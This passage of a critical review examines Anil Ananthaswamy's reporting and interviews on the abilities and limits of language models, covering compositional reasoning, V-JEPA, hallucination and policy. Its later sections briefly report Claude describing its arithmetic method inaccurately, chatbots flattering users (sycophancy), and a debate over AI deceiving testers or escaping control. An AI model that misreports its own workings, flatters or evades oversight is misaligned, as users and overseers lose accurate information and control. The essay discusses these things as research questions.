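| GPT-3.5, strictest grading | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% | – |

Arora told Ananthaswamy that GPT-4 passed with six skills about 10% to 15% of the time, which is within the range of the published figures.

To find out whether the successes were new, Yu and colleagues used a public collection of training text, since OpenAI keeps GPT-4's secret. They estimated that the average skill occurs in at most 1.44% of sentences and the average topic in 0.22%, and that the collection has at most 50 billion sentences. If skills occur independently, the expected number of sentences with five given skills and a given topic is:

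0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07

So at most about 7% of the five-skill combinations can have appeared in the training text, and GPT-4 succeeded on 12%. For six skills the figures are 0.1% and 8%, so nearly all of its successes must be on combinations that weren't in that text. Yu and colleagues checked only pairs of skills for independence, but correlations among skills would have to make the six-skill estimate about 80 times higher to account for all the successes, which seems unlikely.

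Self-grading is a more obvious weakness. Yu and colleagues checked samples by hand and noticed a small bias towards models from the grader's own family. Human graders were not clearly better, since the scores of five researchers who tried grading differed more from one another than their average differed from GPT-4's scores.

The test is good evidence against the claim that models only repeat combinations they have seen. Geoffrey Hinton told Quanta Magazine that it showed GPT-4 to be "much more than a mere stochastic parrot", and Bubeck called such recombination "the essence of creativity". Bender declined to comment for lack of time, and Ananthaswamy quoted no other sceptic. Another sceptic's view would have helped, because Bender's paper also made a claim about meaning. A program might combine skills in new ways without connecting any of its words to the world, and Skill-Mix can't rule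 that out. Ananthaswamy's wording, that the skills "add up to what some would argue is understanding", is more careful than the headline.

### Multiplication and Einstein's riddle

A year later, in Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*, Ananthaswamy reported on compositional tasks, which require combining the answers to smaller problems. Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues had tested GPT-4 on them in early 2023. It multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. They also tried versions of Einstein's riddle, in which clues about a row of houses reveal who lives where and who owns the zebra. GPT-4 solved every version with two houses and two attributes per house, 10% of those with four of each, and none with the original five.

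To test whether the model had seen too few examples, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, trained the older GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data, which included three digits by three and two by four, but got 2% of four-by-three-digit problems right. Including the working for every training problem didn't help with larger problems either.

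They also spent $50,000 to continue training long after the results had stopped improving, but the network did not start to generalise. Some networks suddenly do so after such overtraining, an effect called grokking that Ananthaswamy had covered in April 2024.

The mistakes show that the model had learned shortcuts instead, as Dziri and colleagues found. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get it right without multiplying the rest. On problems of four digits by two, a size the model had not been trained on, 82% of its correct answers came with at least one error in the working. It could usually do single steps but failed to combine them.

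Dziri and colleagues also argue mathematically that errors accumulate. If each step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a model gets through 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. If the model can't recover from mistakes, its accuracy falls toward zero as problems get longer. In their formula, the highest possible accuracy on very long problems is c/(c + ε), where ε is the chance of an error at each step and c is the chance of recovering from one. With ε at 1%, raising c from zero to 9% raises the limit from zero to 90%. They assumed that a model recovers only by accident, which was reasonable in 2023 but is less so for models that check their work.

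### What the proofs cover

Ananthaswamy discusses these experiments alongside proofs by Binghui Peng, then a doctoral student at Columbia University, and his colleagues. In a typical example, the model receives a list of many people's fathers and many people's birth dates, followed by the question "What is the birth date of Frédéric Chopin's father?" The model must identify the father before it can look up his birth date.

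Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) proved in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* that one layer of attention can't always do this. The layer gathers information from the whole prompt in a single step, before the father has been identified, so it would have to carry every date to be sure of including the right one. With n people and n possible dates, that takes n log₂ n bits. The layer can carry only H(d + 1)p bits, where H is the number of attention units working in parallel, d is the number of entries each one outputs, and p is the number of bits per entry. When H(d + 1)p is less than n log₂ n, the layer must sometimes fail.

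For a layer with 96 units, 128 entries and 16 bits, the limit is about 198,000 bits, so the theorem applies only to lists of more than about 14,000 people. Even for much longer lists, the error rate it guarantees never exceeds a third. Real models also have dozens of layers, so a later layer can look up the date after an earlier one has found the father.

For transformers with several layers, Peng and colleagues relied on a widely believed but unproved conjecture about computer memory. Their result applies only above some unknown problem size, and it doesn't rule out multiplication. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) places multiplication in TC⁰, the class of problems theorists use as an upper limit on what transformers can compute in one pass. Dziri and colleagues accept that transformers can in principle express all the tasks they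 tested. The proofs don't explain GPT-4's 4%, though a reader of the article could easily think they do.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) removed the need for the conjecture in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*. They proved that a transformer with L layers can't follow a chain of L lookups if the prompt is long enough, though for two layers of the size above, their formula requires a prompt whose token count has more than 1,300 digits. They also proved that a transformer can solve the problem with one extra layer, or with only a single layer if it writes down L intermediate steps.

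Ananthaswamy left out both of these results. He wrote that "some compositional problems will always be beyond the ability of transformer-based LLMs", which is true of a model of fixed size that must answer at once. But every finite machine, including a pocket calculator, has problems too large for it to solve.

He did report two partial fixes. Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland and his colleagues added information about each digit's position to the numbers they gave a transformer. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, the transformer added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with 3% without the change. At least for that task, the problem lay in how the researchers presented the numbers. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) traces the difficulty to keeping track of the digits' positions, which was harder for the network than the addition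 itself.

The other fix is chain of thought, in which the model works through a problem in written steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) explains that this helps because a transformer can do many computations in parallel but only a few steps in sequence, unless it writes down results and reads them back. Haotian Ye, who co-wrote *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), told Ananthaswamy that the paper's proof shows what is possible in principle, and that real models may not learn to do it.

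Ananthaswamy concluded that both fixes merely allow "more sophisticated pattern matching". None of the proofs supports this, because they concern limits on how much a network can compute in a given number of steps, not whether the computation should be called reasoning.

### Do the two articles conflict?

The findings are compatible because the tasks differ. Skill-Mix requires combining a few skills and allows many acceptable answers, whereas multiplying long numbers takes dozens of exact steps in the right order and has only one correct answer. Even in Skill-Mix, GPT-4's score fell from 94% to 29% as the number of skills rose from two to six, so the 2024 evidence also showed that combining more skills is harder.

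The conclusions are harder to reconcile. In January 2024 he reported that the largest models seemed to understand text, and in January 2025 that they were "fundamentally matching the patterns they've seen". The main experiments in both articles used GPT-4 as it was in 2023. The second article doesn't mention Arora and Goyal, so readers of both had to work out for themselves how the conclusions were related.

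Later models have weakened the case for what the 2025 article called a "hard limit". *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes a test of rules built from up to five operations, such as doubling and squaring. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 100% on five-operation rules written in symbols when it wrote its own intermediate steps. Llama-3.1-8B, an older model of about the same size, scored 50%. Five operations is still a short chain, and the paper warns against concluding that the model can combine rules without limit.

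Other tests still find failures. In *Composition Collapse* (2026), the older Qwen2.5-7B scored 73–79% on chains of family relationships, which are much like the Chopin question, but 0% on chains of numerical differences. *Playing Psychic* (2026) tested the reasoning models R1 and QwQ on programming tasks made by combining smaller ones. As the tasks grew, the models lost track of the values passed between functions, or repeated themselves until they ran out of space. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes arithmetic with long numbers as still "brittle".

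These are mostly small or older models. In 2026 leading models proved open conjectures in mathematics, which requires long chains of exact steps. Dziri was right that models could fail badly on problems slightly larger than those they had practised, but that limit now seems to change with each generation of models and with how much working they write down.

### Physical intuition from video

Ananthaswamy's October 2025 article for Quanta Magazine, *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment*, is about V-JEPA, a model from Meta that learns from ordinary videos rather than text and has no built-in rules of physics. He begins with a test for infants. Many six-month-olds are surprised when a board moves towards a hidden glass of water and keeps going as if the glass weren't there.

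Many video models learn by predicting missing pixels, so they waste computation on details such as the movement of leaves. V-JEPA predicts a summary instead. During training, one network (an encoder) turns a video with parts hidden into a short list of numbers, and a second encoder does the same for the complete video. A third network, the predictor, learns to predict the second list from the first. It has to predict only the information the encoders have kept, so it doesn't have to reproduce the leaves.

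To test V-JEPA, the researchers showed it possible and impossible events and measured how far its predictions were from what came next. The error rose sharply when, for example, a ball rolled behind an object and never reappeared. On the IntPhys test, V-JEPA distinguished possible from impossible videos with nearly 98% accuracy, while a well-known model that predicts pixels did little better than chance.

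"Surprise" here means the model's prediction error, and "intuition" means that the error is larger for impossible events. Ananthaswamy puts "surprise" in quotation marks at first, but later writes that V-JEPA, "one could say, was surprised". The error alone doesn't justify comparing the model to a baby. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, told him that the model lacks a proper way to represent uncertainty. A large error could therefore mean either that something impossible happened or that the earlier frames gave too little information to predict what came next.

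There is some evidence that the model represents more than surface details. French Tech Journal's *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* describes a 2026 study by Sonia Joseph and colleagues of the model's successor, V-JEPA 2. They found that the network begins to combine motion over time and to separate possible events from impossible ones in a zone about a third of the way through its layers.

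Micha Heilbron, a cognitive scientist at the University of Amsterdam, was impressed that a model could learn such regularities without innate knowledge. He also noted that babies need little exposure to learn them, whereas Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on 22 million videos. With about 60 hours of additional robot data, the team could use the model to plan simple actions for a robot arm. The paper *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, 2025) presents this as planning in the physical world.

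The team also created a harder test, IntPhys 2, on which V-JEPA 2 and other models did only slightly better than chance. Quentin Garrido of Meta, who compared V-JEPA 2's memory to a goldfish's, said one reason is that it can take in only a few seconds of video and predict a few seconds ahead.

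## His own forecasts and his remarks on risk

In his articles, Ananthaswamy mostly reports what researchers think. In interviews between mid-2024 and December 2025, he also gave his own opinions on where language models fail, how far they are from something better and what could go wrong. Some of these opinions can be checked against evidence from 2026.

### Why he dislikes the word "hallucination"

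Keating told Ananthaswamy in *Are We Stuck With AI We Don't Understand?* in December 2025 that he had asked a language model which books he had written. It listed two of Keating's books and added *A Brief History of Time*, which is by Stephen Hawking. Keating asked whether intelligent aliens who studied the mathematics could have predicted such mistakes, and Ananthaswamy thought it would be obvious to them. A model always has a most likely next word, even on subjects it has seen little text about. The same procedure produced the two correct titles and the false one, so Ananthaswamy finds the word "hallucination" problematic.

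He is right about the procedure, but it doesn't determine how often a model makes things up. "I don't know" is also a series of words, and training can make it the most likely one. Much depends on how developers score answers during training. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. If a wrong answer loses a point and "I don't know" still earns nothing, a guess that has probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so the model does better to admit ignorance when p is below 50%.

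Ananthaswamy told Carroll in November 2025 that scaling up language models would not by itself lead to general intelligence, partly because there is "no mathematical guarantee" that their output is correct. There is no such guarantee, but there is none for people's output either, and we still call people intelligent. In mathematics, a separate proof checker such as Lean can supply the guarantee, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. If a model finds a correct proof in 5% of its attempts, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and Lean rejects the wrong ones. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. A library catalogue could do a similar job for Keating's books, but many questions in law, history or medicine have no reliable checker.

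### The Kepler project

For his fellowship project at MIT, Ananthaswamy asked whether a neural network could do what Johannes Kepler did with Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets. His answer was "absolutely not". By his account, Kepler had a few tens of positions for Mars and Jupiter, which is far too little data for a network. Ananthaswamy wrote a simulation to generate years of positions and trained LSTMs, an older type of network for sequential data, on them. The networks learned to predict where the planets would go next but could not produce a law. He suspects that their weights contained something close to Kepler's laws and that the difficulty is extracting it.

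Carroll suggested that the answer must depend on which theories the program can consider. A small calculation supports him. Suppose a program already knows that the length of a planet's year, T, is some power of its distance from the Sun, a, so that T = aᵏ when both are measured relative to the Earth. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and its year is 1.881 times as long, so:

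k = ln 1.881 / ln 1.524 ≈ 1.50

Jupiter, with a distance of 5.203 and a year of 11.862, also gives 1.50. That is Kepler's third law, T² = a³. The program needed only one planet to find it because somebody had already done the hard part of thinking of the right kind of formula.

Ananthaswamy also said that Kepler came with "prior knowledge" of geometry and calculus. Kepler did know geometry, but he died decades before Newton and Leibniz developed calculus. A language model might have picked up similar knowledge from its training text, and Ananthaswamy said it would be interesting to see how one did. His experiment is good evidence about small networks that start from nothing, but it provides little evidence about a model trained on physics textbooks.

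Even a law that researchers manage to extract might not help them much. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), Mario Krenn, a Tübingen researcher who applies AI to physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", but thinks new tools, perhaps AI ones, could break the solutions into manageable pieces. Been Kim of Google DeepMind has tried something similar with chess, by having grandmasters solve puzzles based on ideas from AlphaZero, the company's chess program. They got better at the puzzles and seemed to understand some of the ideas, though it was hard to tell how completely.

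### Too much data, and no learning afterwards

Ananthaswamy often complains that neural networks are "sample inefficient", meaning that they need far more examples than people do. In the newsletter *Understanding AI in 2026*, Potkalitsky contrasts a child with a model trained on 15 trillion pieces of text. Someone reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need more than 80,000 years to get through that much. The comparison slightly overstates how efficiently children learn, because they also learn from what they see and touch, and evolution had shaped their brains before they started.

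He told Keating that developers had already used most of the freely available data. Companies and institutions hold better data in private, but copyright and privacy may keep it out of public models. Models can also generate training text, but the risk, in a phrase he had heard, is that they will "choke on their own exhaust". He therefore expects progress to come from new algorithms. The need for so much data matters less than it first seems, however, because developers have to train a model on it only once. After that, a user can give the model a new problem without any further examples.

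His other complaint is that models don't learn continually. Developers train a model and then freeze its weights. If they simply kept training it on new material, it could lose what it had learned. The table from the start of his book can illustrate this. Weights of (1.6, 0.8) give the right answer, 8, for inputs of 4 and 2. If we train only on the row in which 1 and 2 should give 5, gradient descent moves the weights to (1.96, 1.52). The model then gets the new row right, but its answer for 4 and 2 becomes 10.88. Training on both rows in turn would have led to (1, 2), which fits both, so the usual remedy is to keep mixing in the old data.

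A frozen model can still use new information in its prompt, and Potkalitsky recommends supplying it there when accuracy matters. The model loses that information once the text is gone. Potkalitsky still regards continual learning as the starkest gap between models and people, but this is commentary and not a test result.

### Relativity and the physics of 1915

Carroll described a seminar at which the speaker gave a model some gravitational-wave data and a one-page prompt. Within the hour, the model had written the code, drawn the figures and produced a paper. Carroll could believe AI would do this kind of science, but thought Kepler's kind, which requires a new way of seeing the problem, was much harder. Ananthaswamy agreed and described a thought experiment he had recently heard, which asks whether a model that knew only the physics done before 1915, and nothing about relativity, could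 come up with Einstein's theory. Ananthaswamy first said this was "very unlikely", then corrected himself to "impossible at this point".

A cutoff of 1915 is too late for the test he describes. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and wrote about extending it to gravity for years before he completed the general theory in November 1915, so a model trained on everything up to 1915 would have seen a lot of text about relativity. The training texts would have to end before 1905.

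The test wouldn't work on today's leading models, because their training data includes writing about Einstein. Somebody would have to train a model only on old texts, and there are far fewer of those. If that model failed, it might have lacked enough data rather than the ability to invent. A success would be more informative, as long as the training texts contained no modern prefaces or footnotes and the prompts gave no hints.

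Solving problems that people have already stated is a different ability, and Ananthaswamy had doubts about that too. In a 2024 interview about the book, he told the science writer Ethan Siegel that these algorithms "don't generalize to questions about data that falls outside the training data distribution". He told Carroll much the same in 2025. If he meant that language models can't answer questions whose answers nobody has written down, he was wrong, because leading models proved open conjectures in 2026. He could reply that these proofs only combine known techniques, but so do most proofs by mathematicians, and it would then be hard to say what evidence could count against his claim.

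But people had chosen those questions and knew what an answer would look like. Einstein had to decide for himself that the usual idea of time was the problem. In July 2025, Ananthaswamy reported on a case in between for Quanta Magazine. He described software that designs better physics experiments than people do, though the physicists were still "doing a lot of baby-sitting".

Epoch AI, a research group, found weaknesses of the kind he would expect. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), its staff gave six recent models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also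 rated their own work above better work by people, which is a serious handicap in inventing a theory, since most first ideas are bad. But few employees invent theories, so the claim that models couldn't invent relativity remains untested.

### Two or three breakthroughs

In April 2025 Ananthaswamy told Sandhill that it would take "a very clear crystal ball" to see even two years ahead. He called language models the wild card, because they might have limitations that no amount of scaling could remove. By November he was a little bolder, telling Carroll that AI was "one or two steps" away from generalising to questions unlike its training data, where a step meant an advance like the transformer. A minute later he said that "something quite transformative" was two or three breakthroughs away.

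This forecast is hard to score. He gave no date and didn't define "transformative", and the timing of breakthroughs is hard to predict. The two breakthroughs he mentions most often, the backpropagation paper and the transformer, came 31 years apart. If the standard is answering questions whose answers aren't in the training data, AI met it within about a year. If he meant the flexible intelligence he described to Siegel in 2024, it may take longer. He suspected then that this would require a machine with a real or virtual body that learns by interacting with its surroundings. He added that many people had thought image recognition was impossible until deep learning solved it.

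### Misuse, opacity and jobs

Ananthaswamy spoke most directly about safety in the Sandhill interview of April 2025. He said that AI would spread more widely and faster than the internet had, and that bad actors would find it easier to use than earlier technologies. His example was deepfakes, convincing fake pictures, videos or recordings. He added that safety would depend on what developers build, how people use it and what safeguards companies add.

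He also warned that neural networks are black boxes, which makes it harder to ensure safety by examining how they work. The mathematics in his book explains how training sets a network's weights but not what a trillion trained weights mean, so a reader could follow every equation and still not know why a network turned down a loan application.

On jobs, he expected AI and robots to take the "low hanging fruits" first, including basic coding, simple manual labour and easily automated mental work. The order may instead depend more on how precisely an employer can define a job than on how hard people find it. AI has succeeded with open conjectures, which are hard to prove but have a clear question and a definite answer. Epoch AI's tasks were often vaguer, and the models fell short on them.

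### Is research stuck with language models?

Keating asked about lock-in, where an early technology becomes so common that better ones can't replace it. One of his examples was the QWERTY keyboard. Ananthaswamy hadn't thought of AI in those terms but called the worry "spot on". The internet supplied enough text to make language models work, and their success attracted money. He thinks this has probably reduced funding for models that would learn from fewer examples or use less energy. He doesn't blame graphics chips (GPUs), because other kinds of machine learning also depend on multiplying matrices.

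He has two alternatives in mind. One is the world model, which learns to predict its surroundings and is the idea behind V-JEPA. The other is a network of spiking neurons, which stay silent most of the time, like those in the brain. Such a network could use perhaps a hundredth of the energy. He told Siegel that these networks are hard to train because a neuron that either fires or doesn't has no useful slope for backpropagation. Researchers now substitute an approximate slope, but the energy savings also require special chips.

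There is some evidence against the worry. According to the podcast episode *Are Large Language Models a Dead End?* (2026), leading researchers who doubt language models have been setting up their own laboratories. Meta, which also makes language models, paid for V-JEPA. None of this shows how much funding the alternatives would have received without the boom, so he may be right on that point. But the comparison with QWERTY is weak. Typists would have to retrain to use a different keyboard, whereas a company could put a different kind of model behind the same chat window, and most users would only notice whether it worked better.

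### Consciousness, and machines that are wrong about themselves

Einstein said that his happiest thought was that a person in free fall feels no gravity. Keating wondered whether a computer would need such feelings to discover new physics, but Ananthaswamy doubted it. He sees intelligence and consciousness as "orthogonal", so a machine could come up with something new without feeling joy or pain. He considers it an open question whether machines could ever be conscious. He sees no reason in principle why they couldn't be if the mind consists entirely of computations that don't require biology, but he called that "a big if".

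This is a reasonable position, though no experiment yet supports it. An AI that proved an open conjecture would show intelligence without experience only if we knew that it had no experience. Intelligence and experience could also be independent in principle and still tend to occur together, as they seem to in animals. If he is right, we can't learn anything about whether a machine can suffer by testing what it can do.

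One of his worries comes from *The Man Who Wasn't There*, his earlier book about disorders of the self. He believes that what we perceive, including our own bodies, is the brain's best prediction, and that a wrong prediction feels as real as a right one. A machine that used predictions to understand its own state could make the same kind of mistake, "hallucinating about itself". He thought simple versions of such a machine were "not too far away" and did not want to imagine where that would lead.

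A mild form of Ananthaswamy's scenario may already exist. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude how it had solved a sum, and it described the textbook method, which was not what its network had done. Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that people may not know how they do mental arithmetic either. He guessed that a model asked about its conscious experience is probably "making stuff up". The arithmetic case is less alarming than Ananthaswamy's scenario because Claude didn't rely on the false description to do the sum, but it does mean that asking a model why it did something is a poor way to find out. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that researchers were inserting "thoughts" into models to test how far they can examine themselves.

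### Loss of control

Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) describes a long-running debate about whether advanced AI could escape human control. Ananthaswamy says nothing about this in his interviews with Siegel, Sandhill, Carroll and Keating. He doesn't discuss whether an AI might pursue goals its makers never intended, deceive its testers or resist being switched off, or what would happen if AI systems began to improve themselves. The interviewers didn't ask him directly, so his silence doesn't show that he dismisses the danger.

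His views on the limits of language models don't settle how much risk AI poses either. An AI that couldn't discover relativity could still do great harm if it had harmful goals, access to important systems and enough skill to use that access.

Keating came close to the subject when he asked whether the aliens could have predicted hallucination and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. Ananthaswamy answered only about hallucination. Sycophancy is more relevant here because it is a small example of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI pursue what its makers actually want. It can arise when developers train a model on people's ratings and people give higher marks to answers they like, so the model learns to please rather than to inform.

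### Do politicians need the mathematics?

In a passage Dubach quotes from the book, Ananthaswamy argues that practitioners shouldn't be left to decide alone how to build and use AI. He writes that educators, politicians and policymakers "must come to grips with the basics of the mathematics of machine learning" to regulate AI well. In his summary for the Next Big Idea Club, he adds science communicators and users to this list, and says the mathematics reveals both the technology's power and its limitations.

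One can agree that outsiders should have a say without agreeing that they all need linear algebra. Legislators regulate medicines without studying pharmacology, because they can hire people who have. The best argument for his view is that officials who understand none of the mathematics must trust whatever the companies tell them. An official who remembers the example of a horse shown to a system trained on cats and dogs will at least ask how a system behaves on cases unlike its training data.

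Mathematics can also show that two reasonable demands conflict. The notes to *The Elegant Math Behind Machine Learning* (2024), a podcast episode with Ananthaswamy, mention programs that help decide who gets bail. Suppose such a program predicts who will commit another crime. In each of two groups, it flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
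|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged correctly | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged wrongly | 10 of 50 | 4 of 80 |

A person in group A who would not reoffend has a 20% chance of being flagged, compared with 5% in group B. The program looks fair by the first two measures and unfair by the third. When the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program that flags anyone correctly can equalise all three. Legislators should know this before writing a law that requires equal treatment, but they can't use arithmetic to decide which kind of equality to require.

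In December 2025, Quanta Magazine reported a mathematical argument that the filters on chatbots can never be completely safe. A law that required a perfect filter would therefore be impossible to comply with.

Regulators need testing to learn other things, such as how often a particular model makes something up when it doesn't know the answer. No equation in Ananthaswamy's book predicts that rate, so someone has to ask the model questions and count its mistakes. The tests have problems too. According to Quanta Magazine, Moritz Hardt, who has written a book about AI benchmarks, considers such benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

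The mathematics also leaves out companies' reasons for building models as they do. If customers prefer a confident chatbot to one that often admits ignorance, its maker may earn more by letting it guess. Lawmakers could change that without knowing the mathematics, by making companies publish their error rates or pay for the harm that false answers cause.
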